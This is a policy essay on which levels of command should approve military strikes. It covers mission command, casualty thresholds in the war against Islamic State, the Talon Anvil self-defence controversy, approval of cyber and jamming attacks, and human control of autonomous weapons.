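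When delegation depends on a trigger such as a lost link, an enemy who jams the link helps to choose when authority moves down. That is a reason to decide before the war which decisions will never be delegated. It may also be why Coleman dislikes treating distribution as a back-up plan. He wants forces to work in a distributed way every day, since they will not have time to reorganize each time something breaks.

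Air commanders have delegated the planning of operations before. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American air commander gave a wing based in Turkey three broad tasks in northern Iraq, including attacking airfields and tying down Iraqi troops near the border. The wing's commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, decided how to carry them out and sent out 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. But his superior kept authority over the wing's plans and occasionally assigned it specific missions. The U.S. Air Force presents this as a model of mission command, but it is a fairly cautious example, since one general was delegating to another who had a full planning staff.

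A similar arrangement now exists at lower levels for aircraft maintenance, where decisions are less dangerous than strikes. *Conditions-based authority empowers Airmen* (Blice and Walker, 2025) describes a directive at an air base in Hawaii that sets out which decisions maintainers may make under specific conditions.

### More targets than approvers

One general could not have properly considered every aim point the coalition hit on a busy day of the Gulf War. Hostage and Broadwell say an air operations centre in a large war can run short of staff and communications capacity. They propose handing the quieter sectors to subordinate commanders so that the centre can concentrate on the heaviest fighting.

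The numbers are a good reason to have more approvers, but not necessarily junior ones. A headquarters can also share the work among several of its own officers, as Franks did when he passed approval to his staff in Florida. Lower headquarters can be overloaded too, so the U.S. Air Force allows delegation only down to the lowest level that has enough staff, expertise, resources and communications to do the job. A squadron with nobody to estimate civilian harm would not meet that standard for most strikes near houses.

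Coleman admits that distribution is inefficient. It takes more people in more places, or at least more equipment, and the Air Force has had no extra money for it. He hopes software will do the extra work. But if it can, the same software would let a senior headquarters handle more requests, which would weaken the argument that headquarters would have too many to handle.

### What the person at the scene knows

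Air Force doctrine holds that the people closest to the fight make the best decisions about tactics. It cites Linebacker II, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, as a warning. Planners at Strategic Air Command in Omaha, Nebraska, whose main business was nuclear war, sent B-52s to Hanoi on successive attacks from the same direction and at the same altitude. They forbade defensive manoeuvres on the bomb run and even prescribed the angle of the turn afterwards. The crews knew that these instructions were causing aircraft losses, but headquarters would not listen. By the doctrine's count, 24 bombers were shot down or damaged.

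Distant planners can ignore what crews know. But the crews' knowledge was about how to reach the target and survive, and it would not have helped anyone decide whether the target was worth attacking or who was living next to it. A drone crew that has watched a house for a day may well know the answers to those questions, while a bomber crew at high altitude usually does not.

According to the historian Martin van Creveld, whom Kikuchi cites, a senior commander who takes over decisions becomes more certain of what is happening but leaves subordinates less certain, while one who delegates must accept knowing less. On this account, neither arrangement removes the uncertainty or guarantees that whoever decides understands the scene. The pilot over Djakovica had a closer view of the convoy than anyone at headquarters but still mistook civilians for soldiers.

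### Learning to decide

Hostage began his career flying an early F-16 with a primitive radar and no data link. He recalls that pilots of his generation expected to change the plan in the air without asking anyone. He and Broadwell think that decades of counterinsurgency, with reliable networks and senior officers watching, have weakened some airmen's instinct to act independently. The Air Force similarly admits in its 2023 doctrine that it had kept praising decentralisation while centralising at every level.

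This claim rests on experienced officers' impressions rather than measurement, but it is plausible, and Singer had the same worry about future generals. Its implications are less clear. Hostage and Broadwell mostly recommend training, including an Air Combat Command programme that makes crews practise with their communications and data links interrupted. If exercises can teach the skill, armed forces need not delegate approval of real strikes to teach it. Advocates of delegation can reply that officers take an exercise less seriously when their commander would never trust them with the real decision.

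### Building command from the bottom up

Some airmen would go further and design the whole command system around its lowest levels. *Building the Command and Control of the Future from the Bottom Up*, a 2020 War on the Rocks article by members of a wing that supplies air controllers to the Army, proposed that software survey the battlefield, tell friend from foe and draft options, and that people at the lowest possible level make the decisions.

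They gave four reasons for starting there. Decisions would come faster. The services would cooperate better, because people under fire care more about survival than budget disputes. The hardest technical problems would appear early, because equipment for small teams has to be mobile and work close to the enemy. And a network of many small control posts would be harder to destroy than one built on a few large ones. They also conceded that tactical skill cannot make up for poor strategic decisions.

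Their boldest suggestion is to let many quick decisions at the lowest levels of command determine how aircraft are shared among ground units, which senior commanders now negotiate. This resembles the arrangement that airmen blamed for the defeat at Kasserine, and they do not explain how a team in one valley would know that another team needed the aircraft more.

Kikuchi sees a wider pressure toward control at higher levels. A single strike in the Middle East might need a bomber from the United States, a tanker that belongs to a command in Illinois and a radar aircraft already in the region, and someone has to coordinate them. New American plans for war with China or Russia rely on massing fires from many scattered units at once, which needs still more coordination. Kikuchi suggests that units coordinate directly with one another, guided by a shared understanding of what their commander wants.

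Mulgund gives an example of how scattered forces can fail to combine. In August 1943 two groups of American bombers were to leave England minutes apart, one for Regensburg and the other for Schweinfurt, to split the German defences. Fog covered the airfields. The Regensburg force took off on instruments, but headquarters held back the Schweinfurt force, whose crews had not practised instrument take-offs. The delay let German fighters attack the first force, regroup and then attack the second. The Americans lost about 60 of 376 bombers.

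The raid is hardly a warning against delegation, since headquarters decided to hold one force back. But neither force could have fixed the timing by itself. Galey sensibly argues, though not from this raid, that commanders feel pressure to control everything when a plan depends on exact timing, because any change might wreck it. Planners who want to delegate should therefore write simpler plans.

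He also accepts that decisions belong at the top when they carry a high risk of escalation, involve very scarce assets or have irreversible strategic consequences. For everything else, he wants anyone who keeps a decision at a high level to justify doing so. He warns staffs not to stretch the exceptions until every target counts as sensitive. But officers can honestly disagree about which targets are sensitive. Ryan, in Bosnia, thought that a single bad incident could end his campaign, which would make every aim point an exception.

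### Hoffman's unmanned fires observer

Hoffman makes a narrower and more practical proposal. In 2023 he watched two Ukrainian soldiers in Zaporizhzhia carry out a ninety-second fire mission. The navigator sat beside the drone's pilot, radioed a correction to the gun crew and watched the shell land. Ten years earlier, in Kunduz, Afghanistan, Hoffman had done a version of the same job with a room full of people. He stresses that none of the checks had been dropped, and that the navigator made every one himself because there was no time to ask anybody else.

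According to the Modern War Institute article, US Army manuals have no name for the navigator's job. The manual on observed fires, last revised in 2017, allows an observer to direct artillery through a drone. It covers the subject in four sentences, mostly by comparison with manned aircraft, and does not explain how such a mission gets approved. The main fire support manual, from August 2024, does not list armed drones among the systems that deliver lethal fires. The joint manual calls for "well-trained and qualified personnel" to make engagement decisions but sets no qualification for someone working from drone video. In March 2026, the Army announced a broad rewrite of its drone doctrine. Hoffman complains that the rewrite is about who owns, flies and shoots down drones, and does not change the fire support manuals.

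Project Shrike, software that writes artillery requests for a soldier to accept or reject, makes the gap more pressing. Army Futures Command built it, and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division have tried it at a combat training centre. Hoffman found no publication that sets out what the soldier using it has to know. It is also unclear whether pressing "accept" amounts to a judgement at all.

He wants three changes. The Army would create a position called the unmanned fires observer and define the training for starting a fire mission from drone video and carrying it through approval. Commanders would get a shared display of the airspace up to 500 feet, showing friendly drones, helicopters and the paths of artillery shells. Joint doctrine would recognise the observer's qualification so that the other services would trust it too.

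Hoffman's precedent is the joint fires observer. About twenty years ago the US Air Force could not supply enough controllers to direct air strikes for the Army in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the services agreed on a new qualification for soldiers. These observers cannot approve strikes, but a commander can act on their reports without sending someone else to look, because the commander knows what they had to learn. Hoffman believes commanders would trust a qualified drone observer in the same way, and that this observer would be the natural person to receive approval authority when a fight moves too fast for higher commanders.

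Hoffman anticipates the objection that creating a qualification for people who watch drone feeds would push strike decisions too far down the chain of command. He replies that people at lower levels already make these decisions. A certified controller on the ground can clear an aircraft to release its weapons, while an uncertified soldier looking at the same target cannot, so the certificate is the safeguard. Commanders may already delegate to whoever is watching the drone feed, and they now do so without a standard for assessing that person. He says that creating a qualification "moves no authority anywhere", since the commander still chooses whether to delegate.

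He is right that an untrained approver is worse than a trained one, and anyone who accepts that delegation is already happening should probably accept his proposal. His claim that no authority moves is less convincing, because he wants the qualification to make commanders readier to delegate, and if it works they will delegate more.

Hoffman himself describes the harder problem when he rejects giving the job to the drone's operator, who sees only what the camera sees. The operator may not know what the neighbouring battalion plans, that helicopters took off twenty minutes ago, that a reconnaissance team has moved without reporting its new position, or that artillery is already firing into the next grid square. The unmanned fires observer is supposed to be different because he or she also has the friendly positions and the low airspace on screen.

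That would deal with the helicopters and the artillery if the display worked. It would not show the reconnaissance team, which has not reported its position. It would also show only where units are now, so the observer would not know where the neighbouring battalion plans to be in ten minutes unless someone had explained its plan. Training can teach a soldier to ask about these things, but somebody else has to supply the answers. Hoffman notes that the joint manual warns against relying on any single system to clear fires, including digital trackers of friendly troops.

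So his reply works only for a well-connected observer in a sector whose neighbours keep each other informed. It also deals almost entirely with avoiding friendly troops and aircraft. He does not mention a check for civilians in his account of the Zaporizhzhia mission, and one fast mission is too little evidence to judge how often such teams make mistakes.

### The February 2025 directive

The most prominent recent American decision to delegate strikes involved levels of command far above drone crews. In February 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that relaxed controls on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* first reported the directive, citing unnamed officials for the details. Hegseth confirmed the report on social media, writing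 only "Correct." CBS News could not establish whether the same directive went to other regional commands.

The directive reduced oversight from Washington and widened the range of people US forces could target. Under Joe Biden, strikes had typically focused on the leaders of terrorist groups, and planned strikes went through the Joint Staff and the executive branch. Riley Ceder of Military Times reported that high-ranking officers could now attack without White House approval if the targets were already officially designated as terrorists. An official told him the change was partly a response to commanders' complaints that Washington's involvement had slowed strikes on fleeting targets.

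Earlier rules illustrate the commanders' complaint. According to a leaked 2013 study described by CBS News, seven decision-makers had to agree to an American drone strike in Yemen or Somalia in 2011 and 2012, including the president, the combatant commander, the CIA's chief in the country and the host government. Even before Hegseth's directive, strikes to defend troops or partners in imminent danger typically needed only the combatant command's approval.

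In Dan Lamothe's *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say*, Bradley Bowman, a former Army officer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the change. He told Lamothe that the time between detection and action can decide whether Americans live or die, and that the White House should not manage every strike. But he added that battlefield errors can have major strategic consequences, that troops and commanders need clear operational and ethical guidance, and that "it is important to not swing from one extreme to the other".

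Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operations airman then working at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, also saw advantages in faster approval. He thought the old chokepoints made sense for operations with major geopolitical implications, but not for every operation. A senior defence official told CBS News that the looser process might wear down terrorist groups sooner but increased the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. Jason Dempsey, a former Army officer at the Center for a New American Security, objected to the whole approach. He said that killing people had never been the difficult part for the US military, and that even accurate strikes can create hostility towards the United States.

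In these reports, the power to approve strikes passed from officials in Washington to senior military commanders, who have their own lawyers, intelligence staffs and secure communications. None describes it passing to a brigade, a platoon or a drone team. The argument about fleeting targets may well apply in Somalia, but the arguments about jamming and the number of strikes hardly do, since al-Shabaab cannot cut off an American regional headquarters and the strikes are few compared with those of a large war. An officer who thinks Hegseth was right to trust a four-star general can consistently oppose giving the same decision to a sergeant.

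## Setting the level by the risk and kind of effect

Few officers on either side of this argument want one level of command to approve everything. Galey would keep approval of attacks that risk escalation at the top, and Franks, who had kept so much authority over strikes for himself in Afghanistan, let a radar crew order some strikes in Iraq. The middle position is a general rule that the more harm an attack might do, the more senior the person who approves it must be. The Cipher Brief quotes a passage from the Pentagon's law of war manual that describes procedures in which staffs refer attacks with a higher risk of incidental harm to more senior commanders.

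When the risk of a strike determines who must approve it, someone has to assess that risk first, and that person usually works for the junior commander.

### The casualty scale

The United States used a simple version of the scale in Iraq in 2003. According to WBUR (2016), which drew on documents released by WikiLeaks, Donald Rumsfeld or President Bush had to authorise any air strike that planners thought had more than a 10 percent chance of causing 30 or more civilian casualties. Commanders asked for and got that permission more than 50 times in the early months of the war. Without knowing how many requests were refused, it is hard to tell whether the review stopped any strikes.

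The threshold later varied between wars. A retired officer told Military Times that it was as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the 2007 surge, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. He said it depended on the target's value and on how the local population felt about foreign troops. The threshold was therefore a matter of policy. The law of war sets no such figure, and a strike below the threshold can still be unlawful.

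When the air war against Islamic State began in August 2014, US Central Command set the threshold for civilian deaths at zero, so any strike that might kill a civilian needed a more senior officer's approval. A RAND history, *The Air War Against the Islamic State, Phase I, August 2014–March 2016*, traces how the authority to approve strikes moved down the chain of command. General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, approved the first strikes himself. Lieutenant General James Terry was then the only person who could approve strikes until the autumn, when authority passed to the one-star generals in charge of the strike cells, the operations rooms that directed aircraft onto targets. In Iraq, an Iraqi or Kurdish official also had to agree to strikes on targets that appeared during operations.

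Benjamin Lambeth, a former RAND analyst, appears to give a different history in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021). He writes that one-star generals gained approval authority in September 2015 or later, when Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland received greater authority from Central Command and passed it to his subordinates in Baghdad and Erbil. The two accounts probably describe different strikes. Lambeth describes strikes that might cause significant civilian casualties, which only the four-star headquarters in Florida could approve for the first year. The one-star generals of 2014 could presumably approve strikes only when none were expected.

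Under MacFarland the scale gained more steps. Officials told Military Times that commanders could now accept up to ten civilian casualties in several areas, though the most senior official said "10 or more". An area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, told Military Times that who decided depended on the risk to civilians: "It's levels. It's how many civilians we believe are potentially at risk." Sometimes MacFarland decided, and sometimes a lower-ranking officer did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* adds that MacFarland's deputy could also decide.

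| Expected harm to civilians | Autumn 2014 to September 2015 | By April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| None | One-star strike-cell commander | One-star strike-cell commander |
| Some | Central Command, for nearly all such strikes | MacFarland, his deputy or a lower-ranking officer, depending on the number |
| Most complex and potentially deadly strikes | Central Command | Central Command in some cases |
| Riskiest missions | Not stated | White House |

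The table is less exact than it looks, because none of these accounts gives the number at which a request passed from MacFarland to Florida, or from Florida to the White House. The first row also depends partly on the interpretation of the two histories suggested above.

In about September 2016 MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, let colonels in the strike cells approve strikes. Lambeth says there were then enough approvers to cover day and night. Townsend later told reporters that rule changes at the end of the Obama administration had been "relatively minor adjustments", according to The Washington Times (2017).

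### Delegating a type of target

Authority also moved down when a type of target came up repeatedly, not only because of the expected toll. Warren said that when a higher headquarters kept seeing the same type of target, it would eventually tell the task force that it no longer needed to see each one. His example was oil trucks, which earned Islamic State much of its money.

This makes sense because a general who has reviewed twenty similar strikes on oil trucks will probably learn little from the twenty-first, and could better spend the time on something unfamiliar. The strikes had still required care. Civilians often drove the trucks, and planners had dropped leaflets telling the drivers to flee before the bombing. By the time a headquarters delegates approval for such a target, it may already have decided what precautions to take.

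Earlier strike requests contain estimates of civilian harm, and only a good assessment after each strike can show whether those estimates were right. In April 2016 the US military acknowledged that it had accidentally killed or wounded 26 civilians after dropping more than 40,000 bombs. A senior defence official who received daily briefings on the war told Military Times that the real toll was almost certainly higher. If a headquarters undercounts the dead, a type of target can look safer to strike than it is, and the headquarters will then delegate approval of those strikes.

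### Was zero too low?

Critics thought the original threshold was far too cautious. Lambeth cites Michael Knights, an analyst who called the rules the most restrictive of any American-led air campaign. Lambeth believes the weak first year prolonged the war by two years or more. He also says the White House always refused strikes on Islamic State's cash stores because civilians might die. If he is right, requiring approval at the highest level had in effect become a way to refuse strikes.

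The RAND history puts less weight on the threshold as an explanation, because the coalition also had poor intelligence on Islamic State, too few people and outdated software for developing targets, and few ground partners able to hold territory. Obama had decided that Iraqis and Syrians should lead. Commanders had set the strict rules partly to keep those partners' support, although RAND's interviewers often heard that Iraqi ground troops found the approvals frustrating.

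A threshold of zero has the defect of sending the same senior commander both strikes with a small chance of killing one civilian and strikes with a high chance of killing many. Adding steps lets that commander concentrate on the strikes likely to kill many. But it also requires a government to accept in advance that lower-ranking officers may approve strikes expected to kill civilians, which it may reasonably refuse to do.

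### When the estimate is wrong

A deeper problem with the scale, wherever the threshold is set, is that the dangerous mistakes escape senior review. If the staff underestimate the danger to civilians, the strike stays with a junior commander, who has less reason to examine the estimate closely. An overestimate sends the strike to a senior commander, who can question it.

This gets worse as information gets worse. Suppose 50 strikes in a campaign of 1,000 would each put ten civilians in danger. If the staff notice the civilians 80 percent of the time, 40 of those strikes reach the senior commander and ten don't. If the campaign then moves into a city where families shelter in cellars, and the staff notice them only 40 percent of the time, 20 reach the senior commander and 30 don't. The danger to civilians is the same, but the senior commander now sees half as many alarming requests and may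 well conclude that things are improving.

The real war had many of the conditions for this. The staff knew least about the most common kind of strike, both before and after it. When Lieutenant General Charles Brown took charge of the air campaign in June 2015, well over 90 percent of strikes were against dynamic targets. Analysts usually needed a set number of hours of unbroken video to look for civilians before a strike on a planned target, but the strike cell did a shortened version of the checks for a dynamic one. A senior official admitted to Military Times that it was hard to know whether people had been trapped in buildings damaged by dynamic strikes.

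Islamic State could also manipulate what the staff saw. According to the same official, its leaders flew their flags over residential buildings, hoping to draw air strikes and blame the coalition for the deaths.

Sending more of these strikes to a general would not necessarily help. A general who receives an estimate of zero from the same staff and the same video is no better placed to spot the mistake than the approvers of the Belgrade embassy strike were. A better fix would be a second trigger, based on how little the staff know. A strike on a building that looked inhabited, but that nobody had watched for long, would have to wait or go up for review even if the estimate was zero. The drawback would be considerable, because in a city like Mosul the rule might apply to a large share of all targets.

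The scale also gives planners who want a quick answer a reason to choose a smaller bomb or attack a bank at night, which reduces the risk to people nearby. But it also gives them a reason to be optimistic about who is in the building, or to look for a category of strike that the scale does not cover.

### Self-defence and Talon Anvil

Self-defence is an exception that needs no approval from above. US rules also allow collective self-defence, which covers designated foreign partners. In Syria, local forces did most of the ground fighting, so the exception covered a large army that was in contact with the enemy much of the time.

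In December 2021 the New York Times reported that a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil had abused this exception. According to a summary of the report in Stars and Stripes (2021), officials described numerous missions on which the cell improperly claimed self-defence to avoid the checks for planned strikes, even when the targets were far from the fighting. Some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets. Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the cell, and senior CIA officials complained to special operations leaders.

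Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who helped write a 2018 report on civilian casualties, told the Times that the casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated. He put it at ten times the rate for similar operations in Afghanistan. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the self-defence claims from that of fighting in Syrian cities.

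Wes Bryant, the former special operations airman who later welcomed some faster approvals under Hegseth, defended the strike cells in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He had directed strikes for generals but was writing for himself, not the Pentagon. The Times had reported that relatively low-ranking Delta Force soldiers ordered most of the strikes. Bryant replied that a senior officer always gives final approval or delegates it to a subordinate commander. The two accounts conflict less than he suggests, because the Times had also reported that senior commanders moved approval down to commanders on the scene.

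His argument about distance is better. He asks readers to imagine gun trucks closing in on friendly troops from miles away, or an artillery piece with those troops in range. Both threaten an attack, and it would be silly to make anyone wait until they were fired on. Distance from the front line therefore can't settle whether a strike was self-defence.

But Bryant's third example is an enemy commander known to have organised earlier attacks who is coordinating more. That description would fit almost any competent Islamic State commander at almost any time. If it is enough to justify a strike as self-defence, the exception covers many of the targets the casualty scale was meant for, and the officer who wants to strike also decides which rules apply. Bryant notes that approval for the other categories could take hours, days or even weeks, which gives that officer a strong reason to classify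 the strike as self-defence.

Bryant also cites a 2018 Pentagon review that found delegation had not directly caused more civilian deaths, though Just Security considered the review too narrow to identify the main causes.

The Pentagon's most detailed public answer concerned a single strike. In March 2019 American aircraft bombed a crowd at Baghuz, the last piece of Islamic State territory in Syria. The Times attributed the attack to Talon Anvil. General Michael Garrett reviewed it for the defence secretary, and the Pentagon released his main findings in May 2022. He concluded that the ground commander had struck to defend Syrian partner forces and had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement. He also found that the commander had relied on information that was not fully accurate, and that the strike had killed civilians. Even if these findings are right about Baghuz, they do not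 address the larger charge that the cell routinely claimed self-defence.

Even an honest claim of self-defence weakens the protection the scale gives. CBS News reported on a RAND study of the battle for Raqqa, in which the coalition made self-defence strikes for its Syrian partners on a shortened timeline. The coalition had kept most of its soldiers away from the fighting, so it lacked reliable information to tell fighters from civilians. It had also given those partners no systematic training in avoiding civilian harm beyond a one-hour session on the law of war.

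The self-defence exception should be kept, but its use can be audited. In *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, Waldman and Paradis (2022) propose audits after strikes to deter people from circumventing the targeting process. Audits suit self-defence strikes because they don't delay troops in danger. Auditors from outside the strike cell could take a random sample of these strikes, watch the video and ask what threat the commander had seen. They would quickly notice a cell that claimed self-defence for nearly every strike. They would still need good information about the dead, which was scarce in Syria.

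### Why jamming and cyber attack go higher

Commanders have often found it harder to get permission for non-kinetic attacks than for bombs, even though an attack such as jamming a radio for ten minutes usually kills nobody. If expected deaths alone set the level of approval, junior officers would approve most non-kinetic attacks. Joint Staff J7's *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018), written by a team that observes American headquarters, lists permission for non-kinetic action among the main challenges and tells commanders to be prepared to spend time on it.

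The words kinetic and non-kinetic are poor guides to harm. During the invasion of Panama in 1989, American forces deliberately fired at a point 500 metres from a Panamanian base and used leaflets and loudspeakers to urge the garrison to surrender. This attack was kinetic but was meant to hurt nobody. Conversely, jamming or deception can lure an enemy unit into a place where artillery then destroys it, so an approver who looks only at the jamming or deception misses the purpose of the operation.

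There are four main reasons for keeping non-kinetic approval high, and three of them are easiest to see in cyber attacks.

**Effects can spread.** Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American planners worked out how to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts with a cyber attack. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the plan never won approval because officials feared the damage would spread through the banking system to other countries. Planners can predict a bomb's blast radius fairly well, but they may not know how far damage will travel through a shared network.

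**An attack can destroy a source of intelligence.** In 2008 the US military took down an online forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to watch the extremists who used it. The military argued that the forum was helping people plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, but the CIA wanted to keep monitoring it. According to the Washington Post in 2010, the operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. An officer in Iraq could hardly have judged any of this alone, and might not have been allowed to know who ran the forum.

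**The target may be in a friendly country.** In Operation Glowing Symphony, in 2016, US Cyber Command attacked the accounts and servers that Islamic State used to spread propaganda. Some of the servers were in countries outside the war. The Washington Post later reported that officials in Washington argued over whether to warn those countries' governments, with the CIA and the State Department in favour and the Pentagon against. They were debating this at a time when a three-star general in the region could already approve some bombings that might kill civilians.

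The fourth reason, interference with one's own side, belongs mostly to jamming.

Advocates of lower approval reply that the imbalance can cause deaths. Suppose a staff can silence an enemy command post with either a bomb or a cyber attack. A one-star general can approve the bomb today, while the cyber attack needs approval from Washington and may take weeks, so a hurried staff will choose the bomb. J7 likewise warns that relying only on kinetic fires can escalate a conflict and use up scarce weapons.

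The way headquarters organise planning makes this worse. Berwanger describes separate working groups for bombs and for cyber and information operations, which often come together only when a board is about to make the decision. By then each group has usually chosen its favourite tool. He thinks secrecy, one excuse for keeping the groups apart, is easy to overcome because planners need to know only what effect a cyber weapon can have, not how it works.

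Berwanger is right about planning, but an approver sometimes needs to know how the weapon works, because the details he would withhold determine whether an attack will spread or expose a secret way into a network. The case for delegation is much stronger for isolated military equipment, such as a radar that shares no network with civilians, than for a server in another country.

### From PPD-20 to NSPM-13

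Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy.

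This scale was based on risk, like the one for bombs, but it counted many more kinds of harm, which made it more complete and much harder to satisfy. A staff can often say with some confidence that a strike in the desert will kill no civilians. It is much harder to promise that a cyber attack will not cause a diplomatic row, so a cautious department had good reason to send the request up. PPD-20 also had an emergency exception for defensive action against an imminent threat or ongoing attack when there was no time to ask the president.

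In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13. The government kept the text secret, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. John Bolton, the national security adviser, presented the change as lifting restraints on the government.

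Ney's phrase "well-defined" matters because the president would approve a kind of mission in advance and leave the individual operations to the Pentagon, much as an air defence commander does with a weapons control status. Officials would no longer have to forecast the consequences of each operation before they knew who could approve it, as they did under PPD-20. But a mistake in defining the mission can affect many operations before the White House notices. CyberScoop reported in 2022 that Joe Biden's administration was revising the memorandum to give the White House more oversight, while leaving the Pentagon most of its new authority.

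Presidents still decided on some cyber attacks after delegation. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes and said he had been told that about 150 people might die. Press reports said he approved a cyber attack on Iranian military computers at about the same time. The two options differed greatly in expected deaths but much less in the risk of war with Iran, which gave a president good reason to decide on both.

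### Jamming: a list of frequencies

For jamming, American forces use an older and simpler method, a joint restricted frequency list similar to the no-strike and restricted target lists for bombs. Friendly forces must never deliberately jam "taboo" frequencies, such as international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic that needs shielding for a time. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy frequencies that intelligence staff are listening to, so a commander must weigh the intelligence the force would lose before jamming them.

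The list addresses two of the four reasons for requiring high-level approval, without sending every request up the chain of command. Specialists decide beforehand which frequencies matter, and a unit can then jam any others that its orders allow. How well the list works depends on how well people keep it up to date, and it cannot stop a transmitter from affecting a frequency its operators did not intend to affect.

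In January 2007, US Navy ships on a training exercise in San Diego accidentally jammed GPS signals around the harbour. Mobile phones and a hospital's emergency pagers failed, among other services, and investigators took days to trace the cause. A rule about approving attacks would not have helped much, because no commander had chosen to attack San Diego, but a limit on the power and frequencies that a ship could use near a city might have helped.

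The level of command that approves jamming should probably depend on how far the jamming reaches. A soldier whose small jammer protects one vehicle from drones should be able to switch it on without asking permission, since a drone may arrive in seconds and the signal fades quickly with distance. A powerful jammer that blocks satellite navigation across a region can affect airliners, ambulances and the force's own weapons, so a much more senior commander should approve its use.

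### Influence: the vaccine campaign

In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines. The campaign ran from 2020 into 2021. The military was responding to Chinese claims that Americans had brought the virus to China, and to worries that Beijing was gaining influence by supplying vaccines.

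The Pentagon confirmed to Reuters that it had spread propaganda disparaging the Chinese vaccine, an operation to which senior diplomats had objected. Approval for such operations had been moving down to military commanders, who had previously needed the State Department's agreement. According to Reuters, a secret order that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed in 2019 let commanders go ahead against China and Russia without it.

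The officers who ran the campaign could say that they were answering an adversary's propaganda, which spreads too fast for departments to spend weeks discussing a response. J7 quotes a senior officer who argues generally for broad guidance and quick responses on social media. But diplomats were better placed than officers to foresee what would happen if an ally learned that Americans had told its citizens to distrust a vaccine. They also had less to gain from the campaign, which made their objection worth hearing.

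A collateral damage estimate would not have helped with the false posts about a vaccine, because it deals with blast, fragments and the people near an aim point. Any deaths would have come months later, among people who stayed unvaccinated for many reasons, and nobody has established how many of them had believed the posts.

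## What meaningful human control requires, and of whom

The casualty scale and the list of restricted frequencies both assume that a person chooses what to attack. An autonomous weapon may strike a particular target that nobody chose. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Campaigners and many governments respond that people must keep meaningful human control, which roughly means that someone must have enough time, knowledge of the attack and power over it for it to count as that person's decision.

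People disagree about how much human control is enough. Some want a person to judge each attack. Others hold that a commander has already made the decision by setting the type of target, the area, the time and the weapons control status. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, looks for control in the whole process of planning, approving and carrying out a strike.

### A person for each attack

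In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and they had been fighting for twenty hours. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls that intercepted radio calls, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to indicate the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

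He thinks software might have helped him that day by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He believes soldiers can use the context to tell which, while a computer only compares patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

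Ramos's own story is poor evidence that people judge better than machines. An experienced officer with good troops and several sources of information made a mistake, and a machine could make fewer mistakes than an exhausted platoon leader without understanding what a child is. Ramos argues that the limits of AI are structural and that more data will not remove them, but he does not compare error rates. His story is better evidence that when a person made the mistake, somebody learned of it almost immediately and answered for it.

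Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, has taken a similar position. It fell out with the Pentagon by insisting that people make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. It argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough. Better technology could in principle answer Anthropic's objection, but it would not satisfy Ramos.

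The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed two rules to a UN expert group in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The ICRC does not ask for a person to approve every strike. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

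The ICRC struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. For objects, it worries that their status can change. A tank is a military object whoever uses it, but an army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it by the afternoon, and a weapon set to attack the bus would not detect the change.

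These two rules would be easier to check than a general demand for "meaningful" control, because an inspector could look at what a weapon is designed to recognise. They would still permit some killing without a fresh human decision, because the tanks they allow as targets have crews. They also leave unclear cases, such as the pickup truck with a machine gun in the invented example. Someone has turned an ordinary truck to military use, and lawyers could argue about whether bolting on a gun makes it military by nature.

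### Deciding in advance

Will Thibeau, who directs a military project at the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that armed forces already know how to govern autonomous weapons. In a column that The Blaze (2026) republished, he proposes that commanders set weapons control statuses for autonomous weapons, as they do for air defence crews. A commander who orders "weapons free" does not approve each shot, but has made the decision that matters and is responsible for the consequences. Thibeau would allow permissive statuses only where targets are easy to tell from bystanders.

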